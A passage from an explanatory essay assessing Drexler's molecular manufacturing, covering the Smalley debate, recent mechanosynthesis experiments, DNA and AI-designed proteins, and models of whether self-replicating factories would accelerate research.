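Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the football-shaped molecule carbon-60. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that an assembler would have to control both the atom it was placing and every other atom close to the new bond, and would need a finger for each. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

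Drexler replied that the designs contain no such fingers. The machine would hold a reactive molecule by a larger, stable handle and bring the molecule's exposed end to the target, where it would undergo an ordinary chemical reaction. Chemists routinely make atomically exact molecules without gripping single atoms, and enzymes work by holding molecules together until they bond. Stickiness then becomes a design requirement, because the atom being transferred has to bond more strongly to the product than to the tool. A flat surface can also line up the molecules in place of a tool, according to *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation*.

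In a 2003 exchange of letters with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley argued instead that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Without enzymes, he argued, pushing two molecules together does not ensure that they react in the desired way. This is a better objection than his earlier one about fingers, because Drexler's reply relies on the right reaction happening once the molecules meet, and someone has to show that for every reaction the machine would use. *Nanosystems* analyses a number of these reactions, mainly for diamond-like structures.

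Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves single atoms with scanning probe microscopes, takes a position between the two. In remarks that Open Philanthropy quotes, he says that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis, and that chemistry driven by mechanical force on single atoms is "demonstrably valid". But he doubts that a method worked out for a few carefully chosen materials would extend to nearly all others. Drexler says he never claimed that it would. However, *Engines of Creation* did state that assemblers could build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", so critics had a basis for attributing the broader claim to him.

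None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the debate had settled whether the machines are possible. Richard Jones, a sceptic, wrote in 2004 that Smalley had not delivered the decisive refutation that other sceptics hoped for.

### What living cells prove

Drexler's main evidence that molecular machines can work is that cells are full of them. A ribosome is a programmable machine that builds complex molecules by joining amino acids in the order a strand of RNA specifies. Some enzymes also move their materials mechanically. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* gives the example of fatty acid synthase, which passes a growing molecule from one working site to the next on a tether that keeps it from drifting away.

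Cells show that programmed machines can build molecules with every atom in its place, and that a system of such machines can copy itself. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide in about 20 minutes (1,200 seconds), close to the 1,000 seconds that Drexler calculates for a factory.

Living cells show that molecular machines can work, but they are much weaker evidence for machines made of diamond. No organism builds anything out of diamond. A bacterial ribosome adds roughly twenty amino acids a second, all with the same kind of bond, while Drexler's devices would each carry out a million operations a second. Cells also rely on water to deliver materials and carry away heat. A dry factory would need mechanical parts to do both jobs, or coolant flowing through sealed channels to remove the heat.

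Jones thinks that engineers should learn from how cells work, not just treat them as proof that molecular machines are possible. In *Soft Machines* (2004) and other writings, he notes that biological machines are floppy and use Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules, to bring their parts together and help drive their motors. Cells also use the strong attraction between surfaces at this scale, which makes proteins with matching patches stick together and assemble themselves. A rigid machine gets no help from either effect and has to resist both. Jones suspects that rigid machines would work only in a limited range of conditions. If they need a vacuum and low temperatures, he writes, "their impact and economic importance would be virtually nil".

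Brownian motion is the weaker part of this case. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering argued that bombardment by the surrounding gas or liquid would severely limit an assembler's accuracy. But the formula kT/s holds for any spring in thermal equilibrium, whether in water or in a vacuum. The fluid slows the arm but doesn't increase its average displacement, so a stiff enough arm stays accurate.

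Surface forces are harder to dismiss. *Nanosystems* analyses friction between sliding parts and the stability of surfaces, but a calculation can only include effects that someone has thought of. Carbon atoms at a bare surface may shift from their designed positions and bond with each other, or react with a stray water molecule. Drexler's later designs therefore keep the machinery in a sealed interior that contains nothing reactive except the materials it is working on. A factory could still be useful under this restriction, since chip makers already do much of their work in vacuum chambers. The restriction would be a greater problem for machines meant to operate inside the body.

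Jones also doubts that engineers can outdo evolution, which has had billions of years to find good designs for this scale. He may well be right about the tasks that cells perform. But the absence of diamond machines in nature is weak evidence against them, because evolution can reach a design only through a series of organisms that all survive. Drexler notes in *Engines of Construction* that people used hands of flesh and bone to make tools of steel, and he expects protein machines to build machines from stronger materials in the same way.

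### The 2006 review

At the request of the US Congress, a National Research Council committee reviewed the government's nanotechnology programme, and its 2006 report devoted four pages to Drexler's proposals. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in the calculations. But it concluded that the speed, error rates, energy efficiency and range of reactions that such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

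A correct calculation can be a poor prediction when the result depends strongly on something nobody has measured. If a designer calculates the error rate for an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, and the real stiffness is 5, placement errors will be about 17,000 times more common than predicted. Wide margins protect against this in any one part, but a factory has many kinds of part, and nobody has tested them together.

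The committee recommended funding experiments that could link to the theoretical models. Drexler welcomed the report as the first informed judgement on the subject after twenty years. He also told Open Philanthropy that the recommendation was missing from the executive summary and attracted little attention.

### The soft route and the hard route

The people Open Philanthropy interviewed for its 2015 review generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, though several doubted particular parts of Drexler's proposal. The review surveyed opinion and did not assess the technical arguments. It drew mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, and its author had previously worked with him at Oxford.

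The people Open Philanthropy consulted disagreed about how to begin. Drexler, Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone prefer the soft route, which starts with molecules such as DNA and protein that assemble themselves in water. Moriarty prefers the hard route, which uses scanning probe microscopes to place atoms one at a time.

Drexler's first machine on the soft route would be a kind of 3D printer working in solution. Light signals would control tiny motors that move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. The printer would be too flexible to position small molecules accurately, for the reason given in the stiffness calculation. Later machines would gradually replace the water. They would first move materials mechanically, still relying on random motion to orient them, and would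 eventually work without a liquid.

Jones accepts the start of this route but thinks it completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he cannot rule out the transition on specific technical grounds. The hard route avoids the transition by starting with rigid tools. A microscope tip can hold an atom steady, which self-assembly cannot do, but it makes only one structure at a time, and even a million atoms a second would be far too slow. Self-assembly makes enormous numbers of structures at once.

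### From a possible machine to a forecast

Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that a well-funded and well-organised programme might achieve atomically precise manufacturing in only ten years. Moriarty, speaking optimistically, thought that researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about thirty years, by a method that would not scale up. He considered anything more advanced extremely unlikely within that time. Drexler attributes the slow progress to disagreement about whether the technology is feasible and how to develop it, while Jones attributes it mainly to the difficulty of the science.

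The matter remains unsettled because hardly anyone has funded work on atomically precise manufacturing. The US budget for 2015 gave nanotechnology more than $1.5 billion, but none of it was for a focused programme on this goal. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the idea, had an income of about $814,000 in 2013. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

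The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but rejects much of what Drexler infers from it. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson calls *Nanosystems* impressive and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong. He agrees that a mature factory would produce goods for little more than the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler estimates that if raw materials cost a dollar per kilogram, a powerful laptop would cost about ten cents.

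Drexler argues that such abundance would leave people and nations with little reason to compete. Hanson replies that most economists no longer believe people stop wanting more once they have enough. He adds that energy, raw materials and good designs would still be scarce, and those with less of them would still feel poor.

Hanson also objects to Drexler's view that advanced manufacturing will arrive suddenly, perhaps soon. Drexler worries that the first country to have it could gain a large military advantage. The only argument Hanson finds for a sudden arrival is that finished factories would work quickly. He notes that jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, but it does not follow that the first industrial nation could have taken over the world. The same physics is compatible with progress continuing at today's rate for centuries until it reaches the limits Drexler calculates.

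Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, his percentages leave 63 to 243 years. A reader commented on the essay that the estimate assumes humans do the research, and that machine intelligence could speed it up. The starting percentage is just as uncertain, since there is no agreed way to measure progress from moving single atoms to running a factory.

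## What laboratories have built atom by atom

Experimenters have been able to move single atoms to chosen places since 1989, but getting atoms to form strong bonds in those places is much harder. In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported building carbon structures of up to 18 atoms by pressing molecules against silicon at chosen spots. This is mechanosynthesis of the kind Drexler calculated, on a tiny scale. The success rates allow a rough estimate of how far the method is from making anything useful.

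### Moving atoms with a microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre or less above a surface and applies a small voltage. Electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling, and the current falls roughly tenfold for each tenth of a nanometre the gap widens. By raising and lowering the tip to keep the current steady, the microscope maps the surface atom by atom.

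In September 1989 the physicist Don Eigler used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) to move a single xenon atom. Six weeks later he and Erhard Schweizer spelled out "IBM", their employer's name, with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. According to IBM, this took 22 hours, or about 38 minutes an atom, in a vacuum chamber at about 4 kelvin. Later experimenters built rings of atoms that confine electrons on a metal surface, and then artificial lattices with electronic properties they chose, as *Atomic-scale manipulation and in situ characterization with scanning tunneling microscopy* (2019) describes.

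Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and only weak forces held it to the nickel. Strong materials need covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. The STM can break these too. Electrons from the tip can knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, and a gas let into the chamber then reacts only at the bare spots. Physicists have used this method to make transistors from single atoms. But Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that the gas molecules land at random angles. As a result, the method has placed only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic, with atomic precision.

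### Why the diamond projects stalled

Drexler's designs call for stiff materials such as diamond. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had both worked on the theory, started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build with diamond. They planned to have many tools assembling complex structures in parallel by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030. Only Philip Moriarty's team at Nottingham attempted the experiments. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal describes the project in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), with help from Moriarty.

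Everyone else in the project worked on theory, mainly on a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In the simulations, the pair bonded readily to the diamond but was hard to detach from the tool. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and it took less energy for the pair to come away with the tool than to stay on the diamond. A version of the tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to deliver the pair in four out of five simulations.

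The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* reports a better result from a larger simulation, which used more than 100,000 hours of processor time. In that simulation, the germanium tool placed the pair successfully at both room temperature and 80 kelvin. The physicist titotal doubts that the pair would reliably end up in the higher-energy position, a question that only an experiment could settle.

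Moriarty had complained for years about the lack of experiments. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying, "To date there has not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment." Nobody had even pulled a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. He then won a grant to try mechanosynthesis himself and began in 2008. After ten months, his team had only a few blurred images of diamond.

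The microscope's tip caused the trouble. When a tip loses its sharp end on silicon, the experimenter can usually restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface, where it picks up silicon atoms. Diamond is too hard for this, so Moriarty's team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and return it. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, whereas silicon only needs heating to about 1,200°C. Without clear images, the team could not have told whether a reaction had worked.

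The team switched to silicon and had more success. The Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)* describes using the tip to move pairs of atoms in the surface, which amounts to a mechanical switch but adds no material. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

Work on diamond mechanosynthesis has continued, although titotal, judging from the published literature, concluded in 2023 that the research was "fairly dead" and that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. That year, Freitas, Merkle and several others who later published with CBN obtained a US patent, *Systems and methods for mechanosynthesis*. A paper on CBN's molecular tools, announced in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), followed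 in August 2025.

### Turning the microscope upside down

In an ordinary STM, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment. This is acceptable for imaging but not for chemistry, where the tip is one of the reactants.

CBN swapped the roles of the tip and the surface. The moving part of its microscope is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200°C leaves a clean, flat crystal terrace at the top, tens of nanometres across, where the building happens. A second piece of silicon faces the terrace, with tall, sharp molecules scattered over it. As the terrace passes over one of them, the molecule acts as the microscope's tip and produces an image of the terrace. To change tools, the operator moves the terrace to another molecule, which can immediately inspect the same spot.

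Each molecule is a tool with three parts. Its body is a small, rigid cage of atoms arranged as in diamond, but with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs anchor the cage to the silicon. Two carbon atoms with a protective iodine cap are attached to the germanium at the top. When the operator raises the voltage, the iodine comes off and leaves the end carbon with an unpaired electron, which makes that carbon extremely reactive.

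Barrera and colleagues first used this tool to remove hydrogen. They lined it up with one hydrogen atom on the terrace, set the voltage to zero and brought the two sides together. At first, the energy barrier between the hydrogen and the carbon is about 1.2 electronvolts, too high to cross at 4 kelvin. The barrier shrinks as the gap closes and eventually vanishes. The hydrogen then moves to the carbon because its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower there. This worked in 27 of 28 trials. Mechanosynthesis differs from the earlier methods because the motion itself starts the reaction, without heat, light or current.

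### How two carbon atoms change hands

Adding carbon takes more steps. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues start with a silicon terrace covered in hydrogen, which keeps it from reacting. The silicon atoms lie in rows with troughs between them. The operator uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, which leaves two silicon atoms with one free bond each.

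The operator then strips the iodine from a tool, away from the building site to avoid contaminating the surface, and lines the tool up with the middle of the trough. With the voltage at zero, the two sides approach and retreat repeatedly, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time. After each attempt, the operator takes an image to check for changes.

At the right depth, the end carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms. The carbon pair is now attached to both the germanium in the tool and the silicon on the terrace, so pulling the tool and terrace apart must break a bond. If the germanium bond breaks, the carbon pair stays on the terrace. The pair then leans across the trough and bonds to the other free silicon atom, forming a bridge. A fresh tool images the terrace to confirm the result.

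The calculated energies were 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 for the silicon–carbon bond, which suggested that the silicon bond would break first and the tool would keep its carbon. In the experiments, the germanium bond nearly always broke first. The two values are too close for such calculations to distinguish reliably, so the calculations could not show whether the tool would work at all. The designs for diamond factories depend on many reactions that nobody has tested.

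To make a longer chain, the operator aims a new tool at an existing bridge. The tool's end carbon bonds to the bridge. As the tool retreats, one end of the bridge comes loose from the silicon, the germanium bond breaks, and the chain settles back across the trough with four carbon atoms instead of two. Nobody had reported this four-carbon structure before.

Cowie and colleagues also built two four-carbon chains side by side, which took four transfers. They counted the results of each one separately:

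| Transfer | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Placing a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extending one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extending the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Each rate applies only when the previous structure is in place. If the transfers are independent, multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance that a whole sequence succeeds. The last transfer is probably the hardest because the finished chain beside it is also reactive, and the new carbon can bond to that chain by mistake. In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead.

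The largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms, arranged as nine pairs in the shape of an X. Each pair is bonded to the silicon but not to the other pairs. The longest continuous carbon chain built has four atoms.

Identifying these structures takes some inference, because an STM shows how electrons are distributed, not which elements are present. Cowie and colleagues compared their images with simulations and ruled out known defects. They also matched the two-carbon bridge to one that *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) reports making by a different method, stripping the hydrogen from gas molecules on silicon. The match is a useful check, although both results come from the same company.

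### A tool for removing silicon

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), also from CBN, shows why the hydrogen matters. The team used the same carbon tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and the carbon settled in any of three arrangements. In many of the other attempts, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. If each step goes as intended 54% of the time, five in a row succeed about 5% of the time, so it is unsurprising that the team could rarely plan structures of more than about five steps.

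They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Zero failures in 163 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. They used the tool to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten silicon atoms one at a time.

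These results answer part of Smalley's objection that a reactive tool would not release its atoms. Whether this tool releases them depends on which of its bonds is weakest, and chemists can choose that when they design the tool. They have shown this for only one carbon fragment and one kind of surface, so Moriarty's doubt about extending the method to other materials remains.

### Cold, vacuum and a single laboratory

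All of the carbon placements were done at 4 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum. By the formula for thermal vibration, an arm of a given stiffness shakes about one-ninth as much at 4 kelvin as at room temperature, and about half as much at 77 kelvin. The silicon removals, done at 77 kelvin, are therefore better evidence that the method could work in warmer conditions. Cold also keeps loose atoms from wandering across the surface, and a factory at room temperature would not have this advantage.

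CBN has a commercial interest in the results because it wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. It has filed patents on parts of the work and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, though academics may ask for more data. Cowie and colleagues cite three papers for earlier single steps of mechanosynthesis. Two are CBN's own, and the third, from 2023, is about moving gold atoms.

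Outside responses have been mostly informal. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* calls the work substantial support for Drexler. The article is written for people interested in cryonics, who hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but it concedes that the reactions are few and that independent replication is an open question. On the technology forum Hacker News, gene-h (2026), who posted the carbon paper there, wrote that many people had doubted the process was possible. Another user called the control impressive but expected practical applications to be more than a decade away, because making a material in quantity would take billions of tools working at once.

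The results are more credible because they come with detailed statistics on failures and because the company reported a tool that worked only 54% of the time. Confidence in the results should rise considerably if another laboratory repeats them.

### From 18 atoms to a cubic micrometre

A success rate of 93% is good for a new reaction but poor for manufacturing, because errors accumulate. The chance that nine steps in a row all succeed is about 52%. For a hundred steps, it is about 0.07%, or one in 1,400.

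Speed is a bigger problem. A cubic micrometre of diamond, too small to see without a microscope, contains about 1.8 × 10^11 atoms. Placing them two at a time would take 88 billion transfers, or about 170,000 years for a single tool making one transfer a minute. That rate is illustrative and probably faster than current tools can manage, since each transfer now involves several images. At the same rate, adding a single carbon pair to each of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip would take 150,000 years.

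Error correction could deal with much of the first problem. The operator can already see each result before taking the next step, and Blue and colleagues describe one case of removing a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step. If a microscope could detect and repair 99% of failures, the remaining failure rate would be 0.07% a step, and 1,000 steps in a row would succeed about half the time. A cubic micrometre would still contain about 60 million faults, so a product that size would have to tolerate some. Misplaced carbon would also need its own removal tool.

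Repairs do little to increase speed, which would require faster tools or more of them. Drexler estimated that each device in a factory could perform a million operations a second. At that rate, one device could place the 88 billion carbon pairs in about a day. Sixty million tools, each making one transfer a minute, would take the same time, but each would need its own height control, accurate to within a few hundredths of a nanometre. Nobody has built an array of microscopes anywhere near that large.

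Each tool also works only once, because it gives away its carbon. The tool molecules needed to build a cubic micrometre of diamond would cover about nine square centimetres if they stood 100 nanometres apart. That area is manageable, so the supply of tools is a much smaller obstacle than the time it takes to use them.

Automation should help with the slow routine of approaching, imaging and deciding what to do next. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Such a system could work day and night without an operator. But even if it made a microscope a thousand times faster, building a cubic micrometre would still take 170 years.

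The first uses of atom-by-atom construction are therefore likely to need very few atoms. Cowie and colleagues mention single-molecule electronics and quantum devices in silicon, where placing a few atoms exactly could be worth days of work.

### DNA structures that copy themselves

Self-assembling molecules avoid the problem of speed because billions of them can assemble at once in a drop of liquid. The most developed technique is DNA origami, in which many short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a chosen shape by pinning parts of it together.

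*Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts* (He, Sha and colleagues, 2017) reports a structure, made with this technique, that copies itself. The template is a pair of flat DNA rafts joined side by side. Loose rafts in the liquid carry strands that match those on the pair, so they attach to it in the same arrangement. Ultraviolet light then bonds the new neighbours to each other, and warming the liquid separates the new pair from the old one. Both pairs can serve as templates in the next cycle.

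After 24 cycles the experiment had produced more than 7 million copies, an average growth factor of about 1.93 per cycle. Perfect doubling would have produced about 17 million. The number of copies grew exponentially in an artificial system, without anyone positioning the parts.

The rafts copy an arrangement of ready-made parts. Researchers have to supply the rafts and run the cycles of light and heat, and copying stops when the loose rafts run out. A bacterium, by contrast, makes its parts from simple chemicals. The rafts are also far coarser than the CBN structures, since a DNA double helix is about two nanometres wide, or eight times the distance between neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface.

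### Proteins designed by AI

Proteins can do more than DNA. They speed up reactions, move along tracks and grip particular molecules. Since Drexler proposed in 1981 to start with designed proteins, software has made it much easier to design simple ones that fold as intended. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design.

In 2023 Baker's group published RFdiffusion, an AI system that generates new protein structures. They used it to design proteins that would bind to five chosen targets, and about 19% of the designs they tested did so. That was about a hundred times the success rate of their previous method.

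General-purpose AI can now do some of this work. In November, OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to the news site UA.News's summary of a *Nature* report.

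An 11% success rate would be disastrous for placing atoms but is workable for designing proteins, because failed designs do not spoil the successful ones. If each design has an 11% chance of working, testing twenty gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. Bacteria can then make as many copies of it as needed.

Binding to a target is easier than building something. A protein machine for assembly would have to pick up a part, move it, release it at the right moment and repeat this many times. In the Hacker News discussion, a user with the same name as one of CBN's authors suggested making simple manipulators from protein or DNA and using them to build better ones. In 2023 titotal had already questioned such plans, asking why a floppy biological arm would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope. The arm would not hold the tool better, but there could be trillions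 of arms. It is unknown whether they could carry out any of the reactions done in CBN with one rigid microscope.

### Looking for a trend

Chip trends are easy to extrapolate because companies sold the same kind of product every year and somebody recorded its price and performance. Atomically precise construction has no comparable record. Counting atoms would show a decline, from 35 in 1989 to 18 in 2026. But the later atoms have strong bonds and the earlier ones did not, so neither a fall nor a rise in the count would measure progress.

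Success rates are no better as a basis for extrapolation. CBN's figures of 27 out of 28, 184 out of 197 and 163 out of 163 come from three different reactions within about six months. In protein design, the fall from 19% in 2023 to 11% in 2026 compares a specialised system with a general-purpose one on different tests. The price of DNA sequencing has a long record, with one of the steepest falls in Farmer and Lafond's collection, but the cost of reading DNA is little help in predicting when anyone will build a factory with it.

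Forecasts of the field have had to rely on judgement, and have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. The Nanofactory Collaboration expected more by 2023 than was achieved. That year, titotal described placing a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface as too hard, but within three years CBN was doing it routinely. CBN succeeded by using silicon instead of diamond and turning the microscope upside down, much as chip makers got past the supposed limits of lithography by changing their method.

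Extrapolating progress would require yearly measurements of successful placements per hour for one standard reaction. Going from one placement a minute to Drexler's million a second takes about 26 doublings, or 26 years if the rate doubles every year and 78 if it doubles every three. There are no measurements yet to choose between these doubling times.

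## Whether self-replicating machines would speed up design

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler predicted that computers would take over engineering and that this would bring the first assemblers sooner. He also predicted that assemblers would then build computers on which the engineering would run about a million times faster. Forecasts that put molecular factories many decades or centuries away usually assume instead that people will go on doing the research.

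For this loop to work, machines have to copy themselves, the copies have to supply more computing or more experiments, those have to lead to better designs, and the better designs have to make the next round quicker.

### Drexler's automated engineers

Drexler separates technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with people. Engineering needs only the technical kind, so a machine could design molecular parts without being able to hold a conversation. When he wrote, programs called silicon compilers could already turn a description of what a chip should do into a detailed layout, a job that had taken designers many months.

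His other example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat and others at Stanford University that revised its own rules of thumb. Lenat gave it the rules of a naval war game and a program that simulated battles, and it ran overnight, designing fleets. With its help, Lenat won every round of the national tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. He credited the program with about 40% of the results.

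EURISKO could rely on its simulator because the rulebook defined exactly what happened in a battle. Engineers have no such simulator for molecules. CBN's researchers calculated which of two bonds would break as their tool withdrew, and got the wrong one. Faster computers would allow more accurate calculations, but until they are accurate enough, a program could design thousands of machines that work only in the simulation.

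Drexler's factor of a million is the smaller of two speed ratios between electronic parts and the parts of a brain. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental switches in the 1980s were a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster.

He pictures the resulting machine as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, which uses 15 megawatts and needs three tonnes of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year. These figures are consistent with each other. Ten seconds at a million times human speed is about 2,800 hours, or nearly eight hours a day for a year, and that much water can absorb 15 megawatts by warming about 70°C.

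The comparison shows how fast a mind might run on such hardware, but not how to build one. Drexler concedes that programming a mind "will require new science", which puts it beyond the firm projections he makes for assemblers. He suggests that molecular instruments could instead map a brain in enough detail for engineers to copy it without understanding it. That mapping would require advanced nanotechnology, so it could not help anyone invent the technology in the first place.

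### A factory that supplies itself

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reason to expect nanotechnology to speed up. A group with a molecular factory could make its own solar cells, computers and further factories out of common materials. An improvement in any of these would help the group make all the others, so its gains would compound within the group. A company that writes better software, by contrast, still buys its chips and electricity from others. Its tools may help it write the next version, but they don't make its electricity cheaper.

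Yudkowsky imagines a modern computer sent back to 1950. Its owner could not build a second one without a chip factory and all of that factory's suppliers. But someone who owned a molecular factory and a library of designs could build as many more molecular factories as materials and energy allowed.

Yudkowsky allowed that rivals might keep up with the first group to succeed, since machines might at first make half of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%. Making copies also leaves the design work undone. He thought the assumptions in *Nanosystems* were properly cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumes that a failed part fails visibly, at once and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still spend enormous effort finding out why their programs don't work.

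Automated design would make the advantage of a self-supplying group much larger. Yudkowsky imagines simulated human researchers running at 10,000 times human speed. A group that got its improvements fifty minutes before its rivals would gain nearly an extra year of research. He uses this example to illustrate how unstable such a race could become, and does not expect events to happen that way.

Self-replicating factories can lose most of their advantage if they can't make a small share of their own parts. Suppose that a 100-kilogram factory makes 99 kilograms of its parts and the last kilogram has to be bought. A million factories would need 1,000 tonnes of bought parts. Once the suppliers' stocks run out, the factories can multiply only as fast as the suppliers expand. If the suppliers grow by 10% a year, the number of factories doubles about every seven years, however quickly each one can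 work.

### What copying adds to research

Copying alone increases the number of machines without improving their design. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's early example of a replicator with a billion atoms that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them, with a total weight of about 1.4 milligrams. The last would be as fast and as efficient as the first. If each contained a computer, total computing power would have risen 69-billion-fold, with no gain in operations per joule.

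Self-replicating machines speed up design only if they do research or make it cheaper. In the equation for research effort, a technology's growth rate is αSA^(−β), where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of the technology and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If machines do the research and their number grows exponentially, the technology's doubling time eventually settles at β times that of the machines.

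For chips, β is about 0.19, so machine researchers who doubled in number every year would eventually double the number of transistors on a chip about every ten weeks. For the whole US economy, β is 2.7, so the same growth in researchers would double the technology only every 2.7 years. Both results assume that the billionth identical researcher adds as much as the first, which is doubtful.

The feedback that Drexler has in mind is stronger, because better technology would also make each researcher more productive. Suppose that the number of machines stays fixed, but their effective research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then becomes

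(dA/dt)/A = cA^(1−β),

where c is a constant. If β is below 1, growth accelerates. If β is above 1, progress gets harder faster than the researchers improve, and growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| β | Where the value comes from | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Transistors on a chip | 0.57 times |
| 1 | Dividing line | the same |
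| 2 | Agriculture, lowest estimate | 2 times |
| 2.7 | US economy | 3.2 times |
| 10 | Agriculture, highest estimate | about 500 times |

The agricultural values come from Bloom and colleagues, as reported in *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI and robots could speed up manufacturing. The essay also gives 0.2 for Moore's law, which agrees with the value calculated from Bloom and colleagues' growth rates.

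If β is 0.19 and the doubling time starts at two years, the first doubling takes 1.5 years because growth speeds up along the way. The next takes about ten months, and the one after that about six months. In the equation, A becomes infinite after 3.6 years. If duplicated work made useful research grow only as the square root of effort, this would take about seven years, but growth would still accelerate.

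Real growth would reach a ceiling first. If the energy efficiency of chips, which doubles about every three years, followed the same equation, it would reach the roughly 200-fold ceiling for CMOS in about five years, instead of 23 at a steady rate, and then stop. Feedback shortens the time needed to reach a ceiling but doesn't raise it. Drexler similarly predicted that fields would advance rapidly to the limits of natural law and then stop on a "lofty plateau".

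The value of β for chips probably understates how hard progress gets. Engineers used computers to design chips throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, and silicon compilers took over much of the layout work. The economists measured research effort only by spending on people and equipment, so they missed much of the help from faster computers. If that help was equivalent to effort growing as A^0.3, the true β is about 0.49. Growth would still accelerate under full automation, but each doubling would take 0.70 times as long as the last instead of 0.57.

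There is even less reason to apply the value of β for chips to nanomachines. Chip makers had a working product in 1971 and could use Dennard scaling to improve it. Nobody has a working assembler, so there is no growth rate from which to estimate β. Placing each new kind of atom may require its own tool, its own chemistry and months of trials. If so, early progress would be more like progress in agriculture than progress in chips.

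### Experiments that cannot be hurried

The equation also treats research as a single activity that computers can speed up as a whole. Suppose instead that a fraction f of development time goes on experiments that nobody can hasten, and that machines make everything else k times faster. The total speed-up is

1/(f + (1 − f)/k).

If a tenth of development time goes to work other than design, even instant design would make development only ten times faster. The same limit applies to adding processors when part of a program must run in sequence.

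| Share of time in fixed experiments | Design 10 times faster | Design 1,000 times faster | Design a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1/10 | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1/100 | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

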